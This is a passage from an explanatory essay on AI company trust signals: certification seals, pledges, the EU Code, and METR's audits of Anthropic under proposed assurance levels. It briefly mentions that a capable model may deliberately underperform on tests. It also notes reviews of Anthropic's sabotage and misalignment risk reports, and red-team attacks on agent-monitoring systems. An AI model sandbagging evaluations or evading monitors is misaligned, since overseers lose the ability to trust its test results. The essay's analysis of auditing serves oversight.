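Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*, which happens when an offer mostly attracts the people the offerer least wants, as when drivers who expect to crash buy the most insurance. Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year. A well-known bookshop might gain only $5,000 from it, because its customers already trust it. A site that sells email addresses might gain $50,000, because few people would give it their address without the seal. If the certifier accepts both, only the second site has a reason to apply. But if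 the certifier requires applicants to stop selling addresses, and stopping would cost the second site $100,000, that site won't apply. In Spence's model of signalling, careful and careless senders gain equally from readers' trust. Here the careless sender gains more, so a weak check is even less likely to keep it out.

TRUSTe's checks were weak. It relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves, and it revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2014 it settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual checks.

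The seal's quality seems to have declined gradually. None of the 61 sites certified in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures are approximate, because Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour. They fit his suggestion that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and less trustworthy sites could then benefit from it by buying the seal. The seal stayed valuable because some visitors were slow to notice the change or never did.

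BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. If its 287 sites had been no better than the rest, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would have produced three or fewer roughly one time in fourteen. The apparent advantage was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions either. His data therefore can't establish that the stricter seal picked out better sites, although the seal clearly avoided TRUSTe's problem.

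This comparison matters for any scheme in which applicants pay the certifier. Edelman argued in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers are unlikely to enforce tough rules if they earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a refusal. But BBBOnLine also charged fees, up to $7,000 a year, so fees can't be the whole explanation. Edelman attributed much of the difference to BBBOnLine's closer checks and a tradition that discouraged lenient reviews. Those checks were slow, though, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when he wrote. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

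### The allegations against Delve

Certifiers of AI management systems also take fees from the companies they examine. Accreditation and professional rules on independence are supposed to stop the fees from affecting the result, but they work only if auditors examine the evidence themselves.

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for assessments such as SOC 2, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's security controls. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy software. In March 2026, an anonymous author who claims to work for a former Delve client alleged that the company drafted auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that the auditors then approved them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The author also accused Delve of supplying ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

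Delve denied this. It attributed the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc., and it compared itself to a maker of tax software, which doesn't sign anyone's accounts. Infinity Compliance quotes the company as saying, "We have never signed an audit report." The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that on 3 April the founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign". Co-founder Karun Kaushik said the accusations mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

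The next day, Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with its backer Y Combinator. Kaushik apologised for gaps in its operations during a period of rapid growth and offered all customers free new audits. A reporter for Gazetteer SF had contacted the 11 clients named in the accusations, and none of those that answered defended the company. The allegations remain unproven. Clients may leave a supplier just to avoid bad publicity, and an apology for gaps is not an admission of fraud.

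DeepDelver also describes why a client might accept a weak check. The author's company adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. It could publish a "trust page" listing its security measures before it had done any of the work, and the author says that more than half of those measures were never in place. The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales call, with a second certificate included. If this account is accurate, the deal would have appealed most to companies that wanted the paperwork for a sale and could not easily have passed a real audit, though other clients may have believed they were getting a real audit.

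None of this is evidence against Anthropic's certificate. DeepDelver focuses on SOC 2 and claims that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients used one of two audit firms, neither of which was Schellman. But the dispute suggests that a buyer should check any company's trust page for the name of the firm that signed the report, the report's scope, and whether the auditor designed its own tests.

### Who kept the Seoul and White House promises

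A company can sign a pledge without satisfying a certifier, so readers can learn little from the signature until the promised work is due. Ten months after the Seoul deadline of February 2025, at least eight of the twenty signatories, including six of the original sixteen, had published no safety framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework at two of those six, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

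Companies' 2023 promises to the White House are much vaguer, and so harder to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and gives a point only if the company's own publications contain enough evidence.

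The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple got four points (13.3%), though it had signed only in July 2024. These companies all accepted the same eight commitments, so a reader could not have told from the signatures alone which companies would later show that they had kept their promises.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, was a much better guide. Its six members took the top six places, each scoring at least 66.7%, while none of the other ten companies scored above 53.3%. This doesn't mean joining made them more careful. The members include some of the largest AI companies, which have more staff to write safety documents, and the Forum publishes guidance partly meant to help companies meet commitments of this kind.

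Some companies earned points for promises that didn't apply to them. The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and pictures had the highest average score, 92.2%. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for it, but only eight made models that produce sound or pictures.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none scored above 66.7%. (The article gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% can be right, because these scores cannot average more than 21%.) A company with good security could still score zero, because it might keep its defences secret to avoid helping thieves, and it had promised public reports only on such matters as its models' capabilities, limits and safety tests. Wang and colleagues think companies could safely say more, since each security indicator had been met by at least one company.

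The vague wording also made scoring difficult. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or 75.6%. If each said yes about as often as in the final scores, they would have agreed on half of the judgements by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.5. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous commitments as a main source of disagreement. One was "protecting children". Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

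The scores also can't show how much the pledge changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what counts as fulfilment and have companies report their progress, for example after six months.

### What signing the EU Code shows

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more practical effect, because it changes how a regulator treats the company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet their duties under the AI Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

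A signature therefore shows that a company has chosen the code as its way of demonstrating compliance. A careful company might sign because it already does most of what the code requires, and a less careful one because it hopes to face fewer questions. At first, a signature didn't show that a company had the measures in place. The code was new, so the AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

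The list of signatories can also change. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. Accexible, which was on an earlier list, no longer appeared. Companies may withdraw at any time, but the list doesn't include reasons for changes, so a reader can't tell a withdrawal from a merger or a correction.

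A full signature involves more work for some companies than for others. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, appears on the same list as OpenAI, although the safety chapter is aimed at the few companies with the most advanced models. Other companies may sign that chapter too, and the Commission expects them to specify which of their models it will cover. A customer would need that information to know what the signature adds.

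xAI's partial signature is easier to misread. It might suggest that xAI accepted only the duties on safety, but the company still has to show by other means that it meets those on transparency and copyright, without what Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) calls the "legal certainty" that signatories get.

Meta refused to sign the EU Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, but it has published a safety framework. Mistral signed both the EU Code and the Seoul commitments but has no published framework. A customer who compared the two companies by counting signatures would therefore prefer the one without a safety framework to read.

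## What outsiders can check, and what an audit adds

A signature on a pledge shows what a company has promised. To find out whether the company kept its promise, outsiders can compare the promise with public evidence or rely on an auditor to whom the company has given access to non-public information. These methods can settle different claims, and some claims can't be settled by either.

### Reading, checking and auditing

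An outsider can establish what a document commits a company to, and whether it contradicts the company's other documents, just by reading them. For example, anyone who reads Anthropic's policy can find that it promises a delay in only two situations.

*Checking* means comparing a claim with public evidence, such as release dates, certifiers' records, court filings and the product itself. Trying the product is the most direct check, but it is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Suppose a chatbot's filter lets through one dangerous request in a thousand. A researcher who tries 300 such requests has a 74% chance of seeing no failure, while criminals who try 5,000 are almost certain to get at least one through.

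*Auditing* means testing a claim against non-public evidence, such as test logs, staff interviews and versions of the model without its safeguards. The auditor must be independent of the company and free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

| Claim | Earliest stage that can settle it | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Our framework forbids releasing such a model without safeguards" | Reading | The framework |
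| "We published the card on launch day" | Checking | Two dates |
| "An accredited firm certified us" | Checking | The certificate and its scope |
| "Our model scored 80% on this public test" | Checking, in part | The product and the test; an audit to find out whether the model saw the questions in training |
| "We ran the promised tests before release" | Auditing | Test logs and dated release records |
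| "Even without safeguards, the model gives little help with biological weapons" | Auditing | The model without safeguards, and specialists to test it |
| "AI has not doubled the pace of our research" | Auditing | Scores of unreleased models, and records of computing and staff |
| "We have no other powerful model" | Auditing, at a level that is barely feasible yet | A complete account of the company's computing |
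| "Catastrophic risk is low" | None | An audit can test the argument but not settle it |

An auditor who tests a developer's argument that risk is low can find faults that readers would miss. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, where the company used a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much.

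METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do the research. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. Readers couldn't have discovered the miscount without the survey answers, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists other evidence they couldn't see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

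### Why publishing more is not enough

Companies could publish their survey answers and more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) argues that this would help, but that transparency alone could never give outsiders well-founded trust. Some details should stay secret, such as how a model might help with a nerve agent, because they would be useful to someone who wanted to make one. Other details mean little to non-experts. Companies also have a commercial reason to judge their own models safe, and Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify their own work.

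Brundage and colleagues expect public evidence to become less informative over time. Companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where customers can't test them, and a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test. They wrote that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had the same access as an ordinary user, and companies sometimes mentioned outside testers in a system card without naming them.

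Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations, such as METR, that evaluate AI systems and would gain from demand for audits. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it doesn't weaken the argument about secrecy. A more serious worry is that companies could use audits as an excuse to publish less. Brundage and colleagues think companies should share more than they do now, whether or not anyone audits them.

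An audit can also be accurate and still mislead. The auditor might examine a company's safest model while staff use a riskier one, or test a filter that the company relaxes the following week. A public service may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly secured server. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction errors* for the mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it. They therefore want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

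### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor saw and how much the auditor had to take on trust. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor assumes | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | The company's statements are largely true | Possible now |
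| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety-related communications | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
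| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and surprise visits | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such testing would catch obvious dangers but miss abilities that take skill to bring out. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks whether the company followed its release rules. An AAL-2 auditor would probably catch a developer that had copied a good framework but never run the tests, because the developer would have no logs to show, though one that forged its logs might go undetected.

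At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company isn't lying, so these audits are best at exposing companies that are honest but careless. They are much less useful to someone who suspects a company of lying. AAL-3 would expose most concealment, including large training runs that the company hadn't disclosed. AAL-4 uses ideas from the verification of arms treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

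They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost less than a day's revenue for the smallest company classified as large under SB 53. In January they thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for reaching both depend on heavy investment starting soon. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined an Anthropic report about sabotage by its models, among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic shared drafts with METR both with and without redactions.

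### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its study, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied staff surveys, headcount, computing use and the test scores of unreleased models.

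*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more than it had expected. METR worked only from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. The study's length and range of records resemble those of an AAL-2 audit, but an AAL-2 auditor would also test systems directly and look at more than one question.

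METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

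Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. The unreleased internal models rule out that argument. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

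The estimate is still uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been greater than the index showed, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but a good deal of research doesn't involve such tasks.

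METR's other finding concerned Anthropic's public statement, in its August risk report, that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely below that estimate than above it, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

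The public sentence was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is a doubling, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about it. They couldn't have learned either from the public text.

The argument over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold continued after the audit. In its review, METR called it plausible that the July models had. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy that it looked as if the company had already crossed it. Better evidence can narrow a disagreement about facts, but informed people may still apply a loosely worded threshold differently.

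### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

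This matters most where the evidence is open to interpretation. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same records. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders who suspect that METR overlooked one can't check.

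Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said more broadly that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said it therefore gives evaluators deep access and asks them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else.

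Anthropic's worry about accelerating other developers is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace could help competitors do the same. But withholding those details also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction protected the public or the company's lead. Someone with no stake in Anthropic could read the full version and judge. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

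The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied a good deal. In September, METR drafted its summary of tests on Mythos 5.1 for the system card, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it (METR, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions to that review, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

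On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Akinai (2026), in the Japanese paper Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. A reader who sees METR's name beside a claim about Claude should therefore check how much access METR had and whether Anthropic could veto publication.

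### Trust but verify, and the White House accord

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could refuse. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but it does not require developers to use them.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's "trust but verify" approach because lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The evidence that companies disclose in the meantime can help lawmakers write better rules later, but only if officials can test it. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and think California will need stronger arrangements for evaluating models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. An official who read "not yet by a factor of 2" last August would have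 needed something like METR's access to question that claim.

The federal government has asked companies to hire auditors but has not required them to. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

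The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish. The deadlines also don't specify how much an auditor will see, whether it can publish its findings, or what happens if those findings are bad. Anthropic describes the accord as a promise to work with external "auditors or evaluators", a phrase that could cover anything from a two-week test of one model to an examination of the whole company. Microsoft and Amazon, which both publish safety frameworks, are not among the six.

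A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that has only public access to its products, or by inviting a team like METR's on terms that let the team criticise it. Readers won't be able to tell which the company has done until they see the contract or the first report.

### Money, expertise and time

Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, so an auditor may go easy on a client to win next year's contract. TRUSTe is a serious example of this problem in certification, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples in accounting. They want companies to pay auditors the same amount whatever the auditors find, but they concede that this isn't enough while an auditor depends on the client for future work. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from a source other than the client.

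METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, although it accepted free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis. It can afford this because of its donors. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. An unpaid evaluator may still hesitate to offend a company that could stop inviting it. METR criticized the August report, which suggests that this risk didn't silence it, but outsiders can't know whether it softened anything else.

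Accountants also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the accord and earned the same from each would exceed this limit, because every client would provide 16.7% of its income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could take on smaller AI companies as well, or that the limit could be higher. They also want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, which will matter for firms such as Accenture, one of the evaluators Anthropic now works with.

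Qualified people are scarce. If each of the six companies had a permanent team the size of METR's, they would need fifteen specialists for the pace of research alone, and others for biological weapons, security and company management. Many qualified people have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Since contributing to Singer and colleagues' report on California, one writer has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

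Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let former employees who disclose their interests do narrow technical jobs for the auditors. A lead auditor could also bring in specialists from security firms or universities, but someone in charge would still need to understand AI well enough to notice what the specialists had missed.

Findings go out of date quickly too. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, those 113 days brought as much change as about seven and a half months used to.

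Brundage and colleagues propose examining each part of a company's work as often as it changes. An auditor might review the company's management once or twice a year and each major release as it happens, and use software to watch for changes in filters and settings. The audit opinion would lapse when the company made a significant change. Nobody has yet agreed what counts as significant, and a company that updates its models every few weeks could be without a valid opinion much of the time.

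Letting outsiders in also creates risks for the company. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time, but an organisation with the secrets of several developers is an obvious target. Companies can reduce the danger by having auditors work on company premises and machines, as Anthropic does with METR. Inspection may also improve a company's security. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents found several new weaknesses, and a similar exercise at OpenAI found more.

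### Proving that a test used the released model

Readers of a system card have to trust that the company tested the same model it released. An auditor can check this by comparing the company's files, and technical proofs could let people confirm it without seeing the model.

One method starts with a *hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number among the billions in a model's weights would produce a completely different hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, so a company can publish the hash without revealing them.

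The company then runs the test in a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The enclave calculates the model's hash and signs a record of the hash and the test result, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The record might show that a model with a certain hash scored 83% on a certain set of questions. Later, the computers that serve customers can sign a record of the hash of the model they are running. If the two hashes match, the company tested the model it released, provided that the chips work as promised and nobody has broken into them.

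An enclave can hide the model's weights from the tester and the test questions from the company, so the company can't train its next model on the answers. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an arrangement on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that customers don't use.

A cheaper method, which AAL-2 includes, is to compare how the two models behave. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to an odd question 70% of the time and a substitute does so 60% of the time. After 100 attempts, chance could easily hide the difference. After 1,000, the auditor would expect about 700 or about 600 "yes" answers, give or take 15 or so, and could tell which model was answering. A very similar substitute would take many more questions to detect.

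Matching weights don't guarantee matching behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so their hashes would match, but Fable blocks many requests that Mythos answers. A proof for customers would have to cover the filters and settings too.

A company can also honestly test a version that doesn't match the one it releases. Anthropic's experts mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards, which is a sensible way to look for dangerous abilities. The company would then need another record showing how it turned the tested version into the released one. None of these proofs would stop a company from running twenty tests and publishing only the best result. Auditors can make that harder by registering the tests and the pass marks in advance.

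### "Audited" as a badge

An audit opinion is itself a safety signal, and people can misunderstand it as easily as they can a certificate. For example, some people assumed that METR had done audits or was providing meaningful oversight. METR explained in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim either.

Accountants use the term *expectations gap* for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do. The gap has lasted through decades of reform. The proposed levels for AI could narrow it, but only for people who learn the scale, since someone new to it might think "Level 1" is the highest.

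Companies can also quote audits selectively. In the summary of its November review, METR reported two findings in one sentence: catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company could quote only the first finding on its website and attribute it to the auditor without writing anything false.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state their scope, level of assurance and reservations in every report. They also propose a public body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, like the one the United States has for the accountants who audit listed companies. The companies in the White House accord will probably have auditors before any such body exists.

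If all six meet the deadline, each can announce in January that it has an independent auditor, so customers won't learn from the announcements which company is the most careful. They could learn more by asking whether the auditor chose its own tests, which requests the company turned down, and whether the auditor has ever published a finding the company would have preferred to keep private.
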